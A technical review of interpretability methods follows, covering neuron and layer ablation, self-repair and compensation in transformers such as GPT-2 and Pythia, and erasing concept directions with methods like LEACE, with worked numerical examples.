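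Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much sentiment information the neurons other than the sentiment neuron carried. They trained linear classifiers to label each review's sentiment from the model's state at the end of the review, using all the neurons, all except the sentiment neuron, or the sentiment neuron alone. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in per cent on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), short film reviews (MR), customer reviews (CR) and full-length film reviews (IMDB).

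| Neurons available | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points, and accuracy on SST rose slightly. Yet the neuron alone came within one point of the full set's accuracy on IMDB and within about three points on the other datasets. Both results are possible because the remaining neurons held much of the same information.

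Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the classifier without the sentiment neuron among its features, and later trained a new classifier for each of the other neurons they removed. Their result therefore concerns the information that remains in the state. It doesn't show how the language model would behave without the neuron, or how the original classifier would have done with its weights fixed. That classifier gave the neuron a conspicuously large weight, so it might have lost more accuracy than the retrained one.

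To see how widely the information was spread, Donnelly and Roegiest trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each with 100 randomly chosen neurons. Most did better than the sentiment neuron alone, whose accuracy fell in the lower tail of the distribution. This compares one neuron with a hundred, so it doesn't show that the sentiment neuron is ordinary. When they trained classifiers on single neurons, some rivalled it, but many predicted sentiment poorly.

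They also removed neurons cumulatively, starting with those the full classifier gave the highest weights. Accuracy on SST matched that of the sentiment neuron when about 100 neurons remained, then dropped steeply. This is much closer to the gradual loss expected if the information is distributed than to the result expected if a single neuron holds nearly all of it.

Donnelly and Roegiest also suggest, on weaker evidence, that some neurons, including the sentiment neuron on SST, hinder the classifier. Removing the sentiment neuron raised accuracy on SST by only 0.11 percentage points, and the best single removal raised it by 0.39, to 92.15%. They used a single train-test split, and the larger gain is the best result from removing each neuron in turn, so some removals would appear helpful by chance. Removing several of the supposedly harmful neurons together brought no substantial improvement.

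The amount of information in one neuron also depended on the method of summarising the text. When the state was averaged over the whole review, the classifier gave large weights to more neurons than when it used only the final state. A claim that one neuron holds the sentiment therefore depends partly on which summary the classifier receives.

According to *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019), Radford and colleagues found that fixing the sentiment neuron's output at +1 or −1 as the language model writes forces the text to be positive or negative. The model must therefore respond to the neuron, which is evidence against the neuron being completely unused. But this doesn't prove that the model needs the neuron to write positive text, because other neurons could produce the same effect when it is missing.

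A direct test would hold the sentiment neuron at its average value while the model predicts or writes reviews, without changing any weights. It would compare the resulting loss of sentiment with the loss from fixing other single neurons, and then from fixing progressively larger groups of sentiment-related neurons. The result for the single neuron would still not cover a sentiment direction, which can draw on many neurons.

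### Spatial units in object-recognition networks

Neuroscientists have found cells in and around the hippocampus that seem specialised for navigation. Place cells respond at particular locations, border cells near walls, and head-direction cells when the animal faces a particular way. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for similar units in networks unrelated to navigation.

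They placed a simulated agent in a virtual room and generated its view in 24 directions from each of 289 positions on a 17 × 17 grid, giving 6,936 images. They fed the images to three object-recognition networks: the convolutional networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They tested each network both after training on photographs and with random weights.

Many units met criteria that neuroscientists use for place, border or head-direction cells, and most responded to more than one of these variables. Luo and colleagues then trained linear decoders to predict the agent's position, direction and distance from the nearest wall. The decoders did far better than guessing on new positions, even when they were trained on images from only 30% of the positions and when the networks had random weights. Neighbouring positions give similar views, so even the activity of a unit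 with random weights can vary with position in a way that a decoder can use.

Luo and colleagues tested whether the decoders depended on the most spatial units by removing units in order of their place, border or direction scores. Decoding error stayed fairly stable even after they removed a large proportion of the highest-ranked units, and removing the same number at random had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest weights in the original decoder raised the error markedly, though some decoding was still possible when most of them were gone.

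Luo and colleagues retrained the decoder after each removal, so their results also measure what a refitted decoder can recover from the remaining units. The results show that spatial information is widely distributed, but they can't show that spatial units are unnecessary for navigation, because the networks don't navigate.

One reviewer of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* wrote that decoding position from many weakly tuned units is unsurprising and doesn't measure spatial cognition. The reviewer argued that to support the paper's claim, one would have to make a network perform a navigation task and then disable its tuned units. The reviewer also doubted that the units were much like the brain's cells, because units tuned to place regardless of direction were a small minority in the networks and were more weakly tuned than real place cells.

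Another reviewer suspected that the virtual room was unusually easy, because its walls had distinctive features that simple visual filters could exploit, and noted that rodents' spatial cells keep responding in the dark, which a purely visual network can't explain. A third asked why the analysis left out grid cells, which respond at regularly spaced locations, and argued that training on spatial errors had in effect turned the networks into navigation systems. That last criticism is mistaken, because only the decoders were trained on spatial errors while the networks' weights stayed fixed.

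In their provisional reply, Luo and colleagues said they were offering a null hypothesis and were not trying to model the brain. If networks without a spatial purpose contain units that meet the usual criteria, researchers need more than those criteria to claim a special role for such cells. Luo and colleagues defended linear decoders as standard practice in neuroscience and pointed out that decoding also worked on networks with random weights. They planned to blur the images to match rodents' vision and to vary the room.

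The reply answers the demand for realism well, since a null hypothesis doesn't have to reproduce every property of the brain. But it doesn't justify calling the brain's spatial cells superfluous. The experiment shows that spatial tuning alone is weak evidence of a spatial function, but these cells could still have one. The journal eLife called the findings important and the direct evidence for the conclusion incomplete.

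Luo and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that clearly tuned spatial cells may be no more critical than cells whose responses are hard to interpret. Lesions in networks trained to track their position from velocity support this and come closer to the test that the reviewer wanted. Deleting grid-like units, which made up 21% to 24% of a layer, or border-like units, which made up 16% to 20%, lowered performance by at most 1% to 4%. Under strict definitions of these types, deleting the same number of heterogeneous units, which fit neither type well, did similar damage. Under looser definitions, deleting grid-like units did slightly more damage in one network design, and deleting heterogeneous units did slightly more in another.

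These lesions test what a trained navigation network can do without, so they are better evidence than the decoders about what the network uses. The small losses suggest that the grid-like and heterogeneous units are both largely replaceable, not that the grid-like units are useless and the network relies on the heterogeneous ones.

### Training networks to be less selective

*Selectivity considered harmful* changes how networks are trained instead of ablating finished ones, because single-unit ablation can miss a unit's importance when other units carry the same information. Ablation also removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it, so it can't show whether the network could have learned the task without selective units.

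They added the average class selectivity index of the network's units to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. This was applied to convolutional networks, with 20 copies trained from different random seeds for each setting. The output layer was exempt because it has to be selective for classes.

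| Network and images | Average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | +2.0 points (51.57% to 53.60%) |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | No reliable change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 2.5 times | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 20 times | About −2 points |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | Reduced 10 times | About −1 point |

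Stronger penalties on selectivity eventually harmed ResNet18. Rewarding selectivity caused a measurable drop in accuracy even at the weakest setting, and accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5. The networks therefore had more selectivity than they needed for accuracy, but adding more did more harm than removing some.

Training could lower the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to directions that combine several units. To check, the researchers searched for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum selectivity also fell as the penalty was made stronger, although it barely changed in the last two convolutional layers. In a comparison that ignores rotations of activation space, the penalised networks also differed more from ordinary networks than from each other, so the penalty had not merely rotated the representation.

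Class information must still have reached the output, since the networks classified images about as well as before. Units with a low index can still carry information about several classes, as the earlier unit C does. Many small differences between classes can also add up across a layer.

Penalising selectivity throughout training in effect refits the whole network. A network trained this way can learn to classify well with units that are much less selective, but a network trained without the penalty may still use the selective units it has.

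Selectivity also changes during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* tracked it in ResNet-50 over 90 epochs, or passes through ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network in the first epoch. Over the next few epochs, it fell back in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

Removing class-selective channels from the early and middle layers did more damage early in training than later, but at every stage it did less damage than removing random channels. In the last group of layers, removing selective channels did more damage than removing random ones throughout training. The earlier finding that removing selective channels from ResNet-50 does less damage than removing random ones therefore doesn't extend to the layers closest to the output.

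The researchers then applied a strong penalty, α = −20, to the early and middle layers. Applying it from the start lowered accuracy for the rest of training, but a network penalised only from epoch 5 did almost as well as an unpenalised one. Waiting a single epoch worked about as well as waiting until epoch 5. Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs didn't help.

This need not contradict the gains from penalising selectivity in ResNet18. Those gains were largest at α = −1, and the same penalty made little difference in ResNet-50, even when applied from the start of training. Only much stronger penalties seriously harmed ResNet-50. The networks and images also differ, so the best penalty for one may not suit the other.

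The 2023 paper suggests, as an explanation, that the network is nearly linear early in training. Early and late layers therefore have similar activity, and later layers could use class-selective units in earlier ones as a shortcut to a rough answer. As training continues, the network finds better solutions and the selective units remain as leftovers. The similarity measurements fit this explanation but don't prove it. If it is right, a trained network's readout would hardly use some of the selective units it relied on earlier in training.

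### Removing half of a pattern

An ablation can also fail to change behaviour because it removes too little of the information. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (Nordfors, 2026) gives an example in which the share removed is roughly known. Nordfors searched Qwen3.8-27B, which has about 1.1 million feed-forward neurons, for neurons that carry "archetypes", patterns of relations that recur in different fields, such as a tipping point in an ecosystem or a legislature.

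In each layer, Nordfors ranked the neurons by their contribution to an archetype and selected from the top until the set accounted for about half of the archetype's weight. Together, the sets contained 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, or about 4% of the total. Nordfors set them all to zero while the model read a text and named its pattern and subject. As a control, Nordfors zeroed random sets with at least as many neurons in every layer.

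The intact model described one text as a "critical transition" in ecosystem resilience. Without the tipping-point neurons, it called the pattern the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate themselves, but it still placed the text in ecology. With the ecology neurons silenced instead, it still described a critical threshold but placed the text in biophysics. In all the examples Nordfors presents, silencing random neurons changed neither the pattern nor the subject that the model named.

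Nordfors expects some answers to stay the same with other texts and prompts, because half of the archetype's weight remains. As with logit margins, whether an answer changes depends on how far ahead it was. If "tipping point" scores 10 and the next-highest answer scores 4, halving the first score still leaves "tipping point" ahead, 5 to 4. If it had started at 6, halving its score would put it behind, 3 to 4. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that the silenced neurons were unimportant, or that the model has a second copy of the pattern.

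Covering more of the pattern would require ablating more neurons, which makes the test less specific. Few neurons serve only one archetype or topic, which Nordfors links to superposition. Ablating one set therefore also removes part of every other pattern that depends heavily on the same neurons. These side effects appear in the ecosystem example, where the model still named ecology but called the text nonsense.

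The examples are also a favourable selection. Nordfors wrote the texts for the test, ran it on all of them and then chose cases in which the archetype disappeared and the topic survived. On most texts, silencing the archetype's neurons removed the pattern and silencing random ones didn't, but the topic also survived in fewer cases. Nordfors gives no rates for either outcome and doesn't disclose how the neuron maps were made, so other researchers can repeat the silencing but can't check how the sets of neurons were produced.

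The scoring may also have made some partial changes look all-or-nothing. A program counted an answer as lost if it was closer to a different group of answers. For a text about competing preprint servers, the intact model named "network effects" and described a self-reinforcing cycle. After silencing, it named a "self-feeding loop", which the program counted as a loss even though it kept a central part of the original answer. One would expect partial changes after removing half of a distributed pattern.

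Nordfors expects ablating a direction to be more precise than ablating a set of neurons. Ablating a set silences some neurons completely, including whatever they contribute to other patterns, and leaves the rest of the archetype's neurons untouched. Ablating a direction can instead remove a different amount from each neuron, according to that neuron's weight in the pattern.

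## Compensation by later layers

A model may keep its answer after an ablation through redundancy, where other units already supply enough of the same information, or through self-repair, where later parts of the network change their output once the ablated component is gone. Suppose a model prefers the right answer by a logit margin of 5.0, with 2.0 coming from one component and 3.0 from the rest of the network. If the rest still contributes 3.0 after a researcher removes the component, the margin falls to 3.0 and the answer survives through redundancy. If the rest now contributes 4.5, the margin falls only to 4.5, and the additional 1.5 is self-repair. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so the researcher needs to know the margin and the component's own contribution to it to tell them apart.

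### Direct and total effects

In a transformer, each attention head and feed-forward layer adds a vector to the residual stream. Apart from a rescaling step at the end, the logits depend linearly on the sum of these vectors, so one can split the logit margin into a contribution from each component. A component's direct effect is the fall in the margin when its own contribution disappears and every other contribution stays the same. Its total effect is the fall when the network recomputes everything that comes after it. The difference is the compensation:

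compensation = direct effect − total effect

In the example, the direct effect is 2.0, the total effect is 0.5 and the compensation is 1.5. A study that reported only the total effect would understate the component's direct contribution by a factor of four. The direct effect minus the total effect can also be negative. If later components depend on the missing output, their contributions shrink too, and the total effect exceeds the direct effect.

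A later component that used to contribute nothing might provide the extra 1.5. Alternatively, a later component might have been lowering the margin by 1.5 in response to the ablated one, and now stops. In the second case, the ablated component was raising the margin by a net 0.5 in the intact model, because its direct contribution of 2.0 also caused the later reduction of 1.5. The total effect of 0.5 is then a fair measure of the component's net contribution, though it is far below the direct effect.

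### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across compensation while tracing how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads near the end of the network, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. The researchers replaced each head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. With all three heads replaced, the logit margin between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%.

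After Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, other heads had large direct effects on the logits. They called the eight with the largest effects backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that backup heads also copy names in ordinary text when nothing has been ablated.

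Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed that later layers can compensate for an ablation even in a model trained without any dropout. They studied a 32-layer language model from the Chinchilla family with seven billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated each attention layer and each feed-forward layer in turn, replacing its activity with activity from other prompts. Before and after each ablation, they measured every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred next word.

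Ablating attention layer 18 on one prompt increased attention layer 20's contribution to the preferred word's logit. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lowered that logit, also lowered it less. Compensation was strongest for ablations of middle layers, where the two changes together reversed about 70% of the drop in the logit.

The compensation was fairly predictable across prompts. At layer 23, a straight line relating compensation to direct effect explained 92% of the variance. But the compensation was incomplete on average. *The Hydra Effect* reports a slope below one at every layer past the 13th, which means the ablations still did some damage.

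It is unclear why training would produce this compensation, because a model in normal use never loses a layer. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break components and so favour networks that can work without them, but they did not test this.

Later layers can also compensate in models that don't process language. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped, repeated or swapped layers in models that make predictions from tables of data. In one of them, TabPFN(2.5), performance sometimes dropped sharply just after the altered layer and recovered by the end of the network. It typically did not recover when an early layer was altered.

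### Single heads and layer normalisation

Ablating a whole layer is a large intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens (words or pieces of words) for most of their smaller models. For each head, they examined the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. In several model families, they found compensation for many of the heads in later layers.

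Later layers usually made up for only part of the ablated head's effect, and the amount varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens they added back more than the ablation removed, so the right word's logit rose. One head in Pythia-410M had large direct effects on some tokens, but these had no clear relation to how the logit changed when Rushing and Nanda ablated the head.

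Some of the compensation requires no other component to change its output. Before computing the logits, a transformer normalises the residual stream by dividing it by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. A head with a large direct effect usually points in much the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number S′, which enlarges every remaining contribution. With d for the head's direct effect, the right word's logit changes by

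(S/S′ − 1) × logit − (S/S′) × d

If the logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. But rescaling also enlarges the competing logit. If the head contributes 0.5 to a margin of 3 between the two logits, the margin changes by 0.02 × 3 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.45, and most of the loss is visible. Measuring the margin instead of a single logit therefore removes much of this kind of repair.

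Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. They treat this figure as rough because the share took extreme values on some tokens, so they capped it between 0 and 100%. The change in S also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, using zeros reduced S on every token they examined, while resampling reduced it on 91%.

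Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to individual neurons that normally counteract the ablated head and do so less once it is gone. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the final-layer neuron that compensated most offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. They picked that neuron separately for each token, which will exaggerate the role of any single neuron. They suspect that about 40% of the neurons change by small amounts that largely cancel out.

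### Opposition that precedes the ablation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later components counteract a component all the time, in proportion to its signal, rather than reacting to damage, so ablating that component merely removes the counteracting effect. They tested this in versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons had an unusually large influence on the verdict. Setting them to the values they would have for the opposite verdict cut the model's margin by 53% to 57%.

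The researchers then varied the core neurons' activity in steps. They write λ = 1 for the normal value, λ = −1 for the value on the opposite version of the statement, and λ = 0 for the midpoint, which carries no information about the verdict. At each step they measured how much a later unit or direction r contributed to the right verdict, and they fitted a straight line:

contribution of r = ownᵣ + γᵣ λ

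If ownᵣ is 0 and γᵣ is −1.5, the later unit lowers the margin by 1.5 in the intact model and leaves it unchanged when λ is 0. Setting the core neuron's λ to 0 therefore produces 1.5 of compensation, as in the example above, even though γᵣ stays the same.

Of 81 later units and directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, indicating opposition. Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the contributions at two intermediate values, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. A component that switched on only after heavy damage would not follow a straight line, although other smooth curves might fit equally well. The candidates were units and directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion with negative slopes may not hold for later units in general. The main experiment also covers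 only one task.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate suggests. They measured a margin, which rescaling affects less. They also swapped the core neurons' values instead of removing their output, which does not necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream.

If they are right, self-repair is still a change in later outputs caused by the ablation, but the model has no mechanism for detecting damage. Components also often oppose each other in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream and found that each layer partly reverses the one before it in five of seven model families. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' additions was about −0.2, which means that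 the later addition cancels about a fifth of the earlier one if the two are equally long. When the researchers changed the strength of the earlier layer's contribution, the later layer adjusted how much it cancelled, so ablating a layer should also remove some of the opposition to it. GPT-2 lacks this pattern but still shows self-repair, so cancellation between neighbouring layers can't be the whole explanation.

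### Holding later activity fixed

To remove compensation from the measurement, a researcher can run the intact model and save the output of every later component. She then runs it again with the ablation and overwrites each later output with its saved value. If she also holds the normalisation factor fixed, the margin falls by exactly the direct effect. In the worked example, it falls by 2.0 instead of 0.5.

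Holding everything fixed also blocks a component's influence on the answer through later components. Some heads in GPT-2 small help the model answer "Mary" by steering the name movers away from "John". If the name movers were held at their original output, ablating these heads would seem almost harmless. Early layers in the Chinchilla model also had large total effects but almost no direct effect. Wang and colleagues' path patching is more selective because it replaces a component's output only along chosen routes and recomputes the others.

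Holding activity fixed puts the model in a state it would not otherwise enter. Later components computed their saved outputs from a residual stream that included the ablated contribution, but the model now adds those outputs to a stream that lacks it. For example, a head that suppresses a name keeps suppressing it at full strength even after the heads that promoted the name are ablated. The direct effect therefore measures how much a component contributed directly to the output, and does not predict how the model would behave without that component. Rushing and Nanda point out that ordinary ablation can also produce activity that no input would cause, but with ordinary ablation, later components respond to the input they actually receive.

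*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) shows that a partial hold can create even stranger combinations. Gupta and colleagues used the same kind of sentences as Wang and colleagues and ablated name-copying heads in six sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data. They chose the ablations so that the direct effect was about 0.8 logits in each model. They then repeated the test twice, first holding selected backup heads at their original output, then also holding two heads that suppress the predicted name. The table shows how much the margin fell, in logits. Negative numbers mean that it rose.

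| Model | Direct effect | Total effect | Backup heads held | Backup and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, compensation more than made up for the loss. In the two largest, it offset about a third, well below the 70% that McGrath and colleagues found in a model of similar size. They studied a different task and ablated whole layers, so the figures are not directly comparable. The trend with size comes from one task and a single training run per model, but it suggests that near-complete compensation in a small model does not reliably predict the same in larger ones.

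Holding both sets of heads brought the loss close to the direct effect in the 410M and 1B models. In the 2.8B model, the loss was twice the direct effect, evidently because components outside the two sets still responded to an inconsistent mixture of old and new activity. In the 1.4B model, holding the heads also changed the direct effect, to 0.71.

Compensating changes can also cancel each other out. In the 12B model, the changes in all the heads outside the ablated and suppression sets added up to only 0.07 logits, yet holding the selected backup heads fixed increased the damage by 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful responses spread over many heads may occur alongside harmful ones, but have not tested this.

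### From heads and layers to single neurons

Most of this evidence comes from ablating whole layers or attention heads, which usually write much larger vectors to the residual stream than a neuron does. Ahmad and colleagues ablated single neurons, but these were exceptional neurons that each model's verdict depended on heavily. Ablating a neuron that writes little barely changes the input to later components, so they have little to respond to. If ablating a selective neuron changes nothing, self-repair is therefore a possible explanation that still needs to be tested.

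A researcher can test for compensation by repeating the ablation while holding later components at their values from the unablated run. If the margin still doesn't fall, the neuron made no sizeable direct contribution that later components could have replaced. It might still act through later layers, so the researcher should also hold only the components she suspects of compensating and compare the result with holding unrelated ones.

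McGrath and colleagues suggest that earlier ablation studies, including the one by Morcos and colleagues, need reinterpreting because important components may be especially robust to ablation. This possibility is harder to assess in image classifiers such as AlexNet, which have no residual stream. A unit in a middle layer of these networks can affect the output only through the next layer, so its direct effect, as defined here, is zero. Later layers might still compensate for its loss, but measurements on transformers do not show how often that happens in these classifiers.

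## Removing a direction

To ablate a direction v, one subtracts from a layer's activity h the part that lies along v, as in the invented layer of 100 units:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Here h·v is the component of h along v. A layer of three units shows what the subtraction does to each one.

Let the activity be h = (3, 0, 3) and the direction v = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). Its length is one because the squares 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9 add up to 1. The component is

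h·v = 3 × 2/3 + 0 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/3 = 3

and so the ablated activity is

h′ = (3, 0, 3) − 3 × (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) = (1, −2, 2)

Its component along v is 2/3 − 4/3 + 2/3 = 0. The second unit was inactive and now has activity −2, because the subtraction changes every unit with a nonzero weight in v, including inactive ones.

Zeroing a unit is the special case in which v lies along that unit's axis. With v = (1, 0, 0), the component is 3 and the result is (0, 0, 3), which is the original activity with the first unit set to zero. This result still has a component of 1 along the earlier direction, down from 3.

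The replacement value matters for directions as it does for units. The formula sets the component to zero, but a researcher can instead set it to its average value c by adding cv to the result.

### Finding the direction

The simplest method is to average the activity over each of two classes of inputs and subtract one average from the other. If the three units average (5, 3, 2) on positive reviews and (1, −1, 0) on negative ones, the difference is (4, 4, 2). Dividing this by its length, 6, gives the direction v used above.

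Another method is to train a linear probe to tell the classes apart and use its weights, scaled to length one. These weights usually differ from the difference of means, because a probe gives less weight to noisy units.

A third method, distributed alignment search, looks for the direction that most affects the output. It takes a positive input with activity p and a negative input with activity q, and gives the positive input the negative one's component along a candidate direction θ:

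p′ = p − (p·θ)θ + (q·θ)θ

The search then runs the rest of the model, measures how far the answer moves towards "negative", and adjusts θ by gradient descent to increase the effect. It uses the model's output, as attribution does for neurons, whereas class means and probes use only the layer's activity. The difference between selectivity and importance therefore applies to directions too.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) compared these methods in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They fitted each direction to the residual stream at the adjective in sentences such as "I thought this movie was incredible", using a few dozen positive and negative adjectives. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the difference of means and the probe weights had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Both had a similarity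 of 0.87 with the direction from the search.

Directions this similar can still have different effects. Tigges and colleagues took pairs of positive and negative phrases from real film reviews and swapped the components of their activations along each direction in Pythia-1.4b, a language model. The table gives the change in the logit margin, on a scale where 100% would reverse it, and the share of answers that flipped.

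| Direction | Change in margin | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Probe weights | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Difference of means | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Random | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The search direction did best even though Tigges and colleagues had fitted it to the invented sentences, not to these reviews. They report the best layer for each method, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic.

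### Equal means and linear classifiers

Projecting out the difference of means always makes the positive and negative averages equal, because they differ only along that direction. In the three-unit layer, the positive average (5, 3, 2) has a component of 6 along v, and subtracting 6v = (4, 4, 2) gives (1, −1, 0). The negative average is already (1, −1, 0) and has a component of zero along v, so it doesn't change.

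Belrose and colleagues prove in *LEACE* (2023) that when the class averages are equal, no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, which gives every input the same prediction. The proof holds for any convex loss, including the log loss used to train most probes. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum plus a constant, so its average score over a class equals its score on the class average. Because a convex loss curves upwards, the average loss over several scores is never lower than the loss at their average. The classifier's loss is therefore at least what it would be if every input were replaced with its class average. When the class averages are equal, this replacement gives every input the same score, which amounts to a constant guess. They also prove the converse, that if no linear classifier can beat a constant guess on the log loss, the class averages must be equal.

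The guarantee does not cover accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose that, after the removal, the remaining activity for positive inputs is −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 the rest of the time, while for negative inputs it is 1 two-thirds of the time and −2 the rest. Both classes have a mean of zero, but answering "positive" whenever the value is below zero is right two-thirds of the time. A probe trained on the log loss would not learn this rule, because its weight would be zero.

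*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a score for how well a classifier ranks positive inputs above negative ones. It also notes that the averages are exactly equal only on the data used to fit the removal, and that non-linear readers may still recover the concept.

Projecting out a probe's weights does not generally make the class averages equal. In the invented layer of 100 units, the best probe relies almost entirely on the five selective units, so projecting out its weights leaves the signal in the other 95 nearly intact. A refitted reader would still be right 99.8% of the time. Projecting out the difference of means, which for this layer is the vector of gains, would reduce that to 50%.

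Erasing the distinctions among k classes can require removing up to k − 1 directions. The averages of three classes, for example, generally form a triangle. Removing one direction can only flatten the triangle to a line, so making all three averages equal requires removing a second. Belrose and colleagues removed 17 directions to erase 18 parts of speech from BERT.

### Making the smallest change

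The orthogonal projection described so far often changes the activity more than necessary. Making two class averages equal requires removing the difference d between them, but the amount subtracted can vary from input to input as long as it is right on average. The projection calculates that amount from h·v, so noise in any unit with a large weight in v affects the result.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, calculates the amount with weights that take the noise into account. For two classes, its formula reduces to

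h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·d)] d, with w = Σ⁻¹d

where μ is the average activity over all inputs and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each unit varies and which units vary together. The two class averages differ by d, so the term in square brackets differs by exactly 1 between them, and the subtraction makes them equal.

Suppose two units average (1, 1) for one class and (−1, −1) for an equally common second class. Their noise is independent, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first unit and 3 in the second. For an input with activity (1, 5), the orthogonal projection subtracts the plain average of the two values, 3, from each unit and gives (−2, 2). LEACE subtracts an average weighted 9 to 1 towards the first unit, (9 × 1 + 1 × 5) / 10 = 1.4, and gives (−0.4, 3.6). The mean squared change over all inputs is 7.0 for the projection and 3.8 for LEACE. Belrose and colleagues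 prove that no other linear map, with or without an added constant, makes the class averages equal with a smaller mean squared change.

They also tested LEACE on BERT's representations of short biographies. After the removal, logistic classifiers could not predict a person's gender better than chance, but accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### Repeating the removal at every layer

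Removing a direction from a transformer's residual stream at only one layer may not be enough, because later layers can write along it again. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time and trained probes on the layers after it. When they removed it from one of the first seven layers, the later probes lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Later layers had largely restored the information, perhaps from other activity that linear probes could not read.

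Some researchers therefore subtract the same direction at every layer. Others fit a new one for each layer, since a concept's direction may change from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues use a version of the second approach, which they call "concept scrubbing". They fit LEACE to the first layer and apply it, pass the altered activity to the second layer, fit and apply LEACE there, and so on. Fitting all the layers on the intact model would be less reliable, because each removal changes the activity that later layers receive.

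One experiment used concept scrubbing to erase information about parts of speech from seven language models. In LLaMA-7B, this raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. The model therefore relied on something in the removed directions. An orthogonal projection that also makes the class averages equal raised the loss to 3.24, so a researcher who used only that method would have greatly overestimated the importance of parts of speech.

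Even LEACE may do more harm than removing the information requires. In three of the four Pythia models, it raised the loss to between 2.79 and 3.57, while a predictor that uses only word frequencies would score 2.66. Missing information about parts of speech can't explain a loss above 2.66, so the altered activity probably gave later layers misleading input. Li and Janson call this effect spoofing when it results from ablating units.

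### The sentiment direction

Tigges and colleagues tested how much Pythia-2.8b, a larger model in the same family, depends on the sentiment direction. They prompted it with one-sentence film reviews followed by "Review Sentiment:" and compared its logits for "positive" and "negative". They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

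They then ablated the directions from the search at every word and every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its advantage over chance. The logit margin fell by 71%. Ablating random directions changed both measures by less than 1%, even though the model started with only correct answers, so any disturbance could only lower accuracy. A later version of the paper, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), adds a test on longer reviews, in which accuracy fell from 100% to 57%.

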